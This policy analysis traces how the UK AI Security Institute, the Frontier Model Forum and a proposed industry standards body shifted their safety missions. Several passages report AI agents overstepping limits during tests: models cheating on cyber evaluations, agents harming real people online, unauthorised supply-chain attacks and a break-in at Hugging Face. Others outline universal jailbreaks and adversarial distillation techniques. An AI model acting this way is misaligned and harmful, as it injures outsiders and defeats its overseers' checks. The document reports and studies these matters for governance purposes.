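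The institute does not seem to publish staff numbers by team, which would be better evidence, but the team labels on its posts offer a few hints. "Control", for work on supervising models that might be working against their users, first appears in April 2025, and "Model Transparency" in May 2026. "Safety Cases" last appears four days before the renaming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and the institute had planned to sketch such arguments for future models that might escape control. The only later post on the method is an example about safeguards against misuse, so this work may have shrunk or moved to another team.

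No paper title from before or after the renaming mentions bias or discrimination. Ministers seem to have dropped a promise that the institute had hardly begun to keep. The change still matters to people a biased system might harm, because the promise gave them grounds to ask for work on these problems.

Kraus's charge is weaker on misinformation. In September 2025 the institute published a large study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and in December the journal Science published its research on how AI models persuade people. It has also studied models' tendency to flatter their users. Its closest work to promoting the economy is a pilot study, run with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks.

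### The cyber tests of 2026

Security testing did grow, partly because the models improved quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the best models of 2023 at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience in cyber work. By 2025, models had begun to complete tasks that normally require an expert with ten years' experience.

In 2026 the institute tested seven models on long attacks against two simulated computer networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks. The institute also found that recent open models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

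These tests also revealed dangers that involved no human attacker. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of cyber ability. The following month it disclosed an accident in its own testing. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the institute had given AI agents internet access during a cyber test, to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used this access to act against real people outside the test.

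The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most testing around the end of September. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

A test meant to measure what criminals could do had become a study of a model misbehaving on its own. The institute could investigate because it also employed people who work on alignment. It was less prepared to prevent the accident, which is awkward for an office that advises others on safe testing.

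### The statement of October 2026

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, the AI Security Institute turned to how companies build their models. It argued that progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. Some risks now appear while a company is still developing a model, before anyone outside can misuse it. The institute wants to work with developers and others on better practices and controls, which could later inform formal technical standards.

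This is closer to accident prevention than the institute's name suggests. But the institute limited its role, writing that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", so a company that ignores its advice faces no penalty.

Speaking about the institute the same day, Narayan compared the present with the early industrial revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. Britain now has experts on advanced AI but no law for them to enforce, though Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

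### AI Now's criticism

The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the AI industry, responded to the renaming through its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of the most capable models. She argued that these models have security flaws of their own and that adversaries could extract sensitive data from them. She feared that superficial checks in the name of security would give such systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. She also wanted evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

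The institute's published findings seem unfavourable to the models it tests. According to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, the institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safeguards, in every frontier model it tested. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An institute trying to please its partners would have had reason to withhold that finding.

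But these posts do little to answer Khlaaf's criticism about defence. None of the titles since the renaming is about military use, but the institute may do work on it in secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has checked the models the armed forces want to use, or how thoroughly.

Khlaaf's point about independence is stronger. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge the institute highly effective but note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. It depends on their goodwill and has signed partnerships with several of them. The British taxpayer funds the institute, whereas UL Solutions' clients pay for its tests, but a company that disliked a finding could still withhold its next model. There is no public sign that the institute has softened a result for this reason, though such softening would be hard to detect.

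### What protected the safety work, and what exposed it

The institute's staff probably did the most to protect its safety work. The institute had recruited researchers who cared about loss of control and had the skills to study it, and they would have been hard to replace with people willing to study only criminal misuse. Some AI companies told CFG that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, which gave ministers another reason not to disrupt it.

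Steady public money also helped, since a multi-year commitment meant the institute did not have to redesign its research for each new funder. It also represents no industry, so unlike the American Petroleum Institute, which has to defend oil companies, it did not have to defend companies whose models failed its tests. But its staff work for the government, so they are in a poor position to campaign against a minister who narrows their remit.

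The institute's main weakness is that ministers can change it as they please. Kyle needed no vote in Parliament to rename it, drop bias from its remit or add a team working with the Home Office. A minister less worried about loss of control could have dropped that from the remit too. The change preserved more safety work than the one at the American consortium because ministers chose to keep that work, though no rule required them to.

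A law could have given the institute a more secure position. Before the renaming, the government promised binding requirements for the companies developing the most powerful AI systems and a stronger role for the institute, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain regulatory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) records that in December an MP called it "profoundly disappointing" that no AI bill would come in that session and asked for a stronger legal remit for the institute.

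In July 2026 the government abolished the institute's parent department. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that AI policy was moving to the Cabinet Office and that a new UK AI Taskforce would pursue growth. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, so it is closer to both power and politics. In September, Jade Leung, who had helped build the institute as its chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and also security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her two roles could bring safety concerns into the growth effort, but they could also bring the taskforce's priorities into the institute.

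Pressure for legislation has since returned. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published in November, lists protections that Britain lacks, including legal powers to obtain models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reports and a power to stop dangerous activity. Powers like these would make the institute less dependent on companies. Protecting the institute's remit from ministers would take something more, such as a purpose written into law.

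### The international network

Britain's institute also belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which formed in autumn 2024 and has since changed its name too. At a summit in Seoul earlier that year, governments agreed to cooperate through their institutes "to promote the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI". Governments and companies there also promised to agree on thresholds for "severe risks", the point at which a model's abilities would be too dangerous without protective measures. CFG described setting these thresholds as a task that all the institutes now shared.

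By February 2026 the international network of AI safety institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay after its own institute dropped the word "safety". Canada's and Singapore's institutes have kept the word in their names.

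The work has become more technical. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, which covers choosing tests, comparing results, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. It is meant for independent evaluators, whom the network expects to promote "trusted adoption of AI". Reliable tests serve safety because no one can enforce a threshold without them. But the guidance, as the British institute summarises it, covers how to measure a model's abilities, not what level of danger should hold back its release.

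The network's members are still interested in risk. Canada's institute has written about how much evaluators can publish without helping people who want to build weapons, and Singapore's has written about testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions. The network plans to work next on AI agents, the kind of system that caused the British institute's accident.

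## The Frontier Model Forum: from safety to safety and security

The companies whose models the British institute tests also have a joint body. On July 26, 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum to promote the safe and responsible development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Governments were already discussing guardrails for AI when the forum was announced, and the founders wanted it to contribute to that work. They were not responding to an accident, as the nuclear utilities were after Three Mile Island.

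### Aims and entry conditions

The founders gave the forum four aims in a joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*. The forum would advance AI safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge about risks with governments, academics and civil society, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change, cancer and cyberattacks. The research agenda included whether models withstand attempts to trick them, what happens inside a model as it works, and how to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check.

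The Frontier Model Forum's agenda included security from the start, as one item among many. It also included finding good uses for AI, which helps the companies that sell it. The forum had dropped that aim by 2024, so in this respect it moved away from its members' commercial interests.

To join, a company must develop or deploy a model that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. This standard rises as the field advances, but a company slightly behind the leaders can still meet it. The safety conditions in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* were stricter than a trade association's usually are. A member had to acknowledge publicly that its models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for managing those risks, support outside evaluations, and show that its own safety reviews could delay or stop a release. It also had to promise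 at least three years of funding.

Like the codes of Responsible Care, these conditions specify what a company must set up but let the company decide how much risk is too much. The forum published no procedure for outsiders to check an applicant's answers.

The forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the same tax class as most American trade associations. The law allows such organisations to lobby, but the forum has chosen not to. Member fees fund its work. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), and between 55 and 61 percent of its spending in those years went to programmes.

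Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, has been the Forum's executive director since October 2023. Each member has one seat on the operating board. In 2025 the six directors were Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director from Amazon's cloud business. INPO's board consists mostly of chief executives, who can order a plant to change its practices. Policy staff know governments' concerns but presumably cannot halt the training of a model.

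### The mission in 2024 and in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum has rewritten the "about" page that states its mission. The table compares the page's 2024 and 2026 versions.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | "advancing the safe development and deployment of frontier AI systems" | "advancing frontier AI safety and security" |
| Research | "independent research and science of frontier AI safety" | "the science of frontier AI safety and security" |
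| Main concern | Risks to public safety and critical infrastructure | Risks to public safety and security, including weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyber threats |
| Outside advice | A planned global advisory board | None mentioned |
| Lobbying | None | None |
| Funding | Member fees | Member fees |

The forum was using the new mission statement by March 2025, a few weeks after Britain renamed its institute. The political climate may have encouraged the change, but the forum was already working on security before then. It published a brief in July 2024 on how companies protect their models from theft and tampering, and another that November on using AI for cyber defence.

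Adding "security" does not take a subject away from safety, since stopping a chatbot from helping someone spread a virus serves both. The loss of the word "independent" is more worrying. To advance independent research, the forum has to pay or help people it does not control, but it can advance "the science" with its members' own staff. It still uses "independent" when describing its research fund, so the promise now covers less of its work.

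### The advisory board

In July 2023, the founders promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months" with people of diverse backgrounds and perspectives. They repeated the promise in October in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The 2024 page still referred to the board in the future tense and described its members as leaders from across the field, including academia and civil society.

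The advisory board almost certainly never met. *Publications*, the Frontier Model Forum's dated list of its news and reports, contains no announcement of the board's members or of a meeting, and the 2025 annual report names only the operating board. By 2026 the forum had stopped mentioning the idea. The AI Safety Fund had a separate advisory committee to guide grants.

An advisory board has no vote and could not have blocked anything, but an academic member could have asked why a subject had dropped off the agenda, and could have resigned publicly if the answer was poor. The forum does consult outsiders in other ways. Its biology working group, for instance, meets every two months and includes external biosafety experts, who advise on questions the forum has already decided to ask.

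### What the forum published

The next table uses the list of publications for a rough comparison by year. It counts issue briefs, technical reports and research updates, sorted by title. "General methods" covers subjects such as how to test a model before release or set a threshold for dangerous abilities.

| Year | General methods | Weapons, cyber and security | Models' own behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
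| 2023 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2025 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2026, to July | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The forum's output moved sharply towards security in 2026, with papers on cyber risks, nuclear security, the security of AI agents, and agents that use biological tools. But the titles make the contrast with earlier years look greater than it was, because the earlier general papers were also largely about weapons and hacking. The forum's June 2025 report on mitigations covered help with weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyberattacks, and advanced models that act autonomously in harmful ways (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Only the last of these can do harm without a human attacker.

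Autonomous behaviour has received much less separate attention. The only paper in the last column is a January 2026 brief on whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Nothing in the list is plainly about interpretability or the supervision of models on hard tasks, which the founders had both named as research areas. Members do such research themselves and may see no need for a joint body to do it, but a company that studies the inner workings of its own models has no obligation to tell its rivals about the problems it finds.

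The vocabulary on the website has also shifted in smaller ways. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum had workstreams on biology, cyber, AI security and "Safety Frameworks", the documents in which companies explain how they will handle severe risks. By 2026 it had added a workstream on nuclear threats and renamed "Safety Frameworks" to "Frontier Frameworks". The annual report cut "Safety" from the titles of two earlier briefs on these frameworks, though it kept the word in other titles. This looks like rebranding, since the content of the frameworks did not change with the label.

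### The AI Safety Fund

The forum's clearest contribution to outside research is the AI Safety Fund, which the four founding members and philanthropic donors set up in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund independently.

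The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* announced the round in April 2024. The fund invited particular researchers to apply and gave 12 recipients $4 million to develop tests of dangerous biological knowledge, ways to deal with other dangerous abilities, and methods for detecting deceptive behaviour by AI. One result was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, many with original microscope images, that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot a virus experiment. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

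The fund's second round of grants was more open. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 winners, chosen from over 100 proposals, who together received about $5.2 million. Judging by their titles, six of the projects concern cyberattacks, biological threats or other large-scale misuse. Three concern AI systems themselves, including one by Apollo Research on monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users. The other two are harder to classify. So the fund has kept paying for research on models that misbehave on their own, more than the forum's papers would suggest.

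The AI Safety Fund has become less independent. Meridian, its administrator, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum took over the management. The forum did not choose Meridian's closure, but it could have looked for another administrator. Companies on the forum's board now oversee grants to people who may test those companies' models. An earlier version of the forum's *AI Safety Fund* page stressed independent administration. According to the current version, the forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

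The two rounds total $9.2 million, and the annual report puts the fund's size at $12 million, so less than $3 million remained before running costs. The forum has not announced any new contributions, which is a stronger reason for concern than who approves the payments.

### The sharing agreement of March 2025

Sharing warnings was part of the founding plan, but the forum's staff and the companies' lawyers took about a year to agree on what rivals could tell each other. All the members signed the resulting agreement in March 2025. It covers three categories of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

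Vulnerabilities are flaws, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, that could undermine a model's safety or intended function. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and a company might report who is behind them and what traces they leave. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as knowledge of chemical weapons, hacking skill or "model autonomy".

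If Microsoft's testers found a phrase that made their model explain how to disable a power station's controls, the agreement would let them tell the other five companies, whose models may have the same weakness, before anyone published it. In this respect the forum works much like an ISAC, but its agreement also covers biological, chemical and nuclear dangers that most ISACs do not handle.

Ordinary accidents fit the categories less well. If a company's AI agent deleted a customer's files by mistake, with no attacker or dangerous capability involved, its engineers might report this as a flaw that "may compromise the safety" of the model. But the forum describes the agreement as narrowly scoped to national security and public safety, so they might well decide not to report it. INPO routinely shares near misses of this kind.

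The founders also wanted a mechanism linking companies, governments and others. The forum repeats this mandate in *FMF Information Sharing*, but only member companies receive what members share. In February 2026, the forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that it planned to try sharing with companies outside the forum. It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often members share information.

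### How adversarial distillation works

The same month, the forum published a brief on a different kind of danger, adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make small versions that are cheaper to run or fit on a phone. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone trains on the outputs of another company's model without permission, to copy its abilities.

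A company whose model is poor at analysing data could open 200 accounts with a leading AI company under false names. Each account could send 25 requests a day, similar to one Anthropic paraphrased, asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and give conclusions "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". No single account would look unusual. After 30 days, the company would have 150,000 questions with expert answers and could train its own model to reproduce the answers. For the price of some subscriptions, it would have skipped much of the research that made the leading company's model good.

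The reasoning is more valuable than the answers because it teaches the student model how to reach them, so AI companies usually don't show it in full. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several ways around this. A copier can ask the teacher model to solve a problem step by step, to criticise and improve a chain of reasoning the copier supplies, or to mark another model's work and explain the mark. Honest customers make the same requests, so a company usually has to recognise a copier by the volume and repetition of its requests.

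The brief's main argument is that the student gets the skills without the safeguards. In the example, all 150,000 questions are about data, so the teacher never has to refuse a request for a nerve agent, and the student never learns to refuse one. Any separate filters stay on the servers of the teacher's owner. The student may still pick up general abilities, such as reasoning and programming, that are useful for much more than data analysis.

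### Pooling data on Chinese copying

On February 23, 2026, the day the forum's brief appeared, forum member Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused three Chinese companies of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

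Six weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the forum to share information about such attempts, citing people familiar with the matter. Sharing helps because a copier banned by Google may then open an account with OpenAI. The sharing was limited, partly because the companies were unsure what antitrust rules allowed.

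The forum's 2025 agreement probably covers this under "threats", because using fraudulent accounts is unauthorised access. But when members signed it, the forum emphasised weapons and cyberattacks. A mechanism for warning rivals about dangerous abilities had also become a way to stop competitors from catching up, and members did not have to change the agreement's wording.

### The government's response

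On April 23, 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal departments a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), it commits the government to sharing what it knows about these entities with American AI companies, helping the companies coordinate against them, developing best practices with industry, and exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memorandum the first major US response to Silicon Valley's complaints.

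Kratsios objected to copying on both safety and commercial grounds. He wrote that it lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from models, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He also complained that they could sell, at a fraction of the cost, products that seem comparable on some tests. PBS (2026) quoted him accusing them of "exploiting American expertise and innovation".

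A day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to investigate the copying and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. Just Security's analysis *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favoured sanctions but acknowledged that the public debate had so far rested on disclosures by the companies being copied, and that nobody had shown publicly how much any Chinese laboratory depended on distillation.

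In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) backed the accusation in a joint advisory. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies presented the harm mainly as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and that American companies use the same technique. The ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress competition, according to a report in the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026).

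The ministry has its own industry to protect, and its answer that distillation is normal doesn't address the false accounts. But the ministry is right that the campaign against copying serves American commercial interests, because Forum members sell access to their models and a cheaper copy can take their customers. Anthropic also openly cited the national interest. In the post where it warned about bioweapons, it noted its support for export controls "to help maintain America's lead in AI".

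### Telling the two motives apart

There is some evidence that Chinese models are less safe. In the American testing center's assessment, a common jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's most secure model far more often than on American models. This result fits the forum's argument, but one would also expect it if DeepSeek had put less effort into safety training. In that case, a DeepSeek model built without any copying would have failed the same test.

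A better test would compare two models from the same laboratory, one trained with copied outputs and the other without, and measure both their dangerous skills and how readily they use them. If copying makes a model better at hacking and leaves its refusals weak, members are right to treat it as a safety problem, but if it only makes the model better at tasks like writing marketing reports, the harm to members is mostly lost business. The skills that Anthropic found the Chinese companies pursuing, such as coding, reasoning and using software tools, don't show which kind of harm occurred, because they are useful to both paying customers and hackers.

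The companies' conduct could also reveal their priorities. If a Chinese laboratory copied Claude, added refusals as strong as Claude's and kept the model on its own servers, most of the safety objection to the copying would disappear, but the commercial objection would remain in full. A company that cared chiefly about safety would be pleased, and might even help with the refusals.

Misuse that does not reduce members' sales is already common. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, so anyone, including criminals, can download them and train the safeguards out. The result is a capable model with nothing to stop its misuse, which is the danger the forum warns about. The forum has published a brief on distillation but, judging by their titles, none on stripping safeguards from open models. This is a small sign that members' commercial interests affect which dangers the forum chooses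 to address, although some of its reports may discuss open models in passing.

Only the forum and its members can disclose what they tell each other about those who copy models, and so far they have not. If they report everyone who copies models at scale, including American start-ups, they are not acting only to protect the national lead. But the agreement has changed its purpose if members spend more of their meetings on Chinese accounts than on jailbreaks and biological risks.

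The forum's safety and commercial motives are probably both genuine. INPO's advice also makes money for utilities by preventing shutdowns, and this hasn't hurt the reputation of its inspections. The forum's position is more awkward because stopping someone from copying a member's model always raises that member's revenue but only sometimes makes the public safer.

### The no-lobbying rule before Congress

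On June 4, 2026, Meserole told a House subcommittee on cybersecurity that the testimony "will refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

Meserole kept to this in the narrow sense. The testimony endorsed no bill, although the House committee's bill on distillation was pending. Much of it was technical, and part of it explained why the newest models' hacking skills followed a trend that researchers had forecast. In any case, US lobbying law does not count testimony to a committee as lobbying.

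In a looser sense, the testimony contained plenty of advice. Meserole told the subcommittee that efforts to protect critical infrastructure "will be ineffective without a parallel effort to address adversarial distillation". Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, adding in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable", and urged policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels". The forum runs one of those channels, and new ones might require its members to report more than they do now.

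Every item on the list would suit the six companies that fund the forum, and the testimony included no proposal that would burden them much, such as compulsory outside testing. All of this may still be good policy, and the advice about existing channels has a sound reason, since trust takes years to build. But a rule against supporting named measures still lets the forum tell Congress which problems are urgent and what kind of solution to avoid.

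In his testimony, Meserole also adapted the forum's history to his audience. He credited the forum with allocating more than $10 million for "leading-edge AI security research and evaluations". He was apparently referring to the AI Safety Fund, which in 2024 had described its goal as building models "aligned with human values".

Even so, the rule does some good. The forum does not campaign for its members as the American Petroleum Institute does for oil companies, so its staff rarely have to defend a member in public. The companies have their own policy departments for that, and OpenAI and Anthropic have taken their complaints about distillation to Congress themselves. But most of the forum's directors come from those departments, so some of the people who make the companies' case in Washington also set the forum's priorities.

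### What six American members make likely

All six members have their headquarters in the United States. xAI, whose Grok models were also among the targets of Chinese copying, is not a member. The forum will therefore tend to see AI risks from an American perspective. It treats Chinese laboratories as a source of danger, though they could also have jailbreaks to report. Its plan to share information with non-members will be more useful if it eventually includes developers outside the United States.

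Fee funding pushes in a similar direction. The forum's $3 million averaged $500,000 per member in 2025, a trivial sum for companies of this size. If fees are roughly equal, any member could withdraw a sixth of the forum's income once its three-year commitment had run out. The board therefore has a strong reason to choose subjects on which all six agree, such as preventing Chinese copying and bioweapons. Members would find it much harder to agree on whether one of them had released a model too early, and the forum has published nothing that compares its members' safety or criticises one of them.

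The forum's latest work might make such a comparison possible. In November 2026 it released the first version of a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to discover and to use. The forum will check whether different assessors reach similar scores, and is accepting outside comments until December 21.

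Companies can use the scale privately to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. If they also showed one another their scores, as INPO shows utility chief executives one another's grades, a company with many severe jailbreaks would have to explain them to five rivals. The forum has not announced a plan for members to share scores.

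## The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Frontier Model Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning a second joint body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would set common rules for testing the most capable AI models and reporting accidents, and decide who is qualified to audit the companies. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had opened. It cannot have drifted from its mission yet, but its planners are now settling the questions of membership, funding and oversight that decided how older safety bodies turned out.

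The companies have confirmed very little. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The name, timetable and most other details come from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on September 24, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan.

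### From a supervised body to a private one

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, first proposed the authority in his July 14, 2026, essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Initially, companies would voluntarily submit new models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

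Under the design described in Deutscher's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026), the body would test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception, and would renew the tests every three months. Industry would provide most of the money, computing power and technical staff, and a board of independent experts and open-source representatives would oversee the body. It could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

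*Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* names two of Hassabis's rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, among the proposal's supporters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a stronger body, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block model releases from its first day.

The White House was soon reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would have supervised the new body. But the administration had already shown that it would accept few compulsory rules. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, an executive order of June 2026 let companies voluntarily share models with federal testers but could not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. President Trump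 had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

The order for the new body stalled as well. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The companies decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

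This history counts in the companies' favour, because they asked for a supervisor before they planned to do without one. But if the body starts without supervision, its members may grow comfortable with that and have less reason to ask again.

The White House has since endorsed self-regulation. In the autumn of 2026, it and some of the leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes a voluntary document that points towards a self-regulation standard. Londono calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies behind what appears to be the same pledge. If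 so, one of the opponents of the earlier plan accepted a version that nobody could enforce.

### The functions under discussion

The planners have discussed four jobs for SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit independent auditors.

Without common rules, each AI company decides for itself whether to report an incident, to whom and how soon. One such incident occurred during a safety test, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open AI models and code. Companies can also interpret their voluntary promises differently. A promise to test a model "before deployment" could mean before the company's own staff use it or before the public does, and a standard would have to specify which.

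The Center for Offshore Safety accredits auditors for the oil industry, where a federal rule requires every operator to hire an accredited firm. No such rule would back SAFA's auditors. But SAFA could usefully assign the auditors itself and pay them from a common pool, which the oil center does not do. That arrangement made pollution auditors in Gujarat far more honest.

The planners have not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the federal testing center. The center already does some testing, but some of those involved doubt that it has the resources for the tests frontier models now need, and they want further tests in addition to the center's. If SAFA ran tests, it would be testing its founders' models with their money, but leaving all testing to the center would make it depend on an office that has lost its permanent director and stopped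 publishing its research.

### Who might lead it and who would fall under it

According to 李, the planners have discussed several people for chief executive, chair and other posts: Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the testing group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the federal testing center. Some of these people had not yet been approached, and others may no longer be under consideration.

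The list seems designed to reassure both political parties. The scientific advisers know the most about testing models but would presumably have the least authority. Christiano would have ties to the government and to a company subject to SAFA's standards.

SAFA would set its own threshold for which models need evaluation. The planners expect the first round to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though any of them could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The membership rules have not been settled, so a company might fall under SAFA's standards without having any say in them.

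### How FINRA works

The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers and gets much of its power from the law. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes, all funded by its members' fees.

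If a broker makes needless trades in a client's account to earn commissions, FINRA can demand the firm's records, fine the broker and bar them from the industry. The firm cannot avoid this by leaving FINRA, because federal law requires nearly all firms that trade securities with the public to belong. The broker can appeal the penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules, so members cannot quietly weaken them.

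| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Industry plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms dealing with the public | Voluntary testing, later a condition of release in the US | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | No US release for models that fail, once testing is compulsory | None set out |
| Government supervisor | SEC | SEC, according to press reports | None |
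| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Independent experts and open-source representatives | Undecided |

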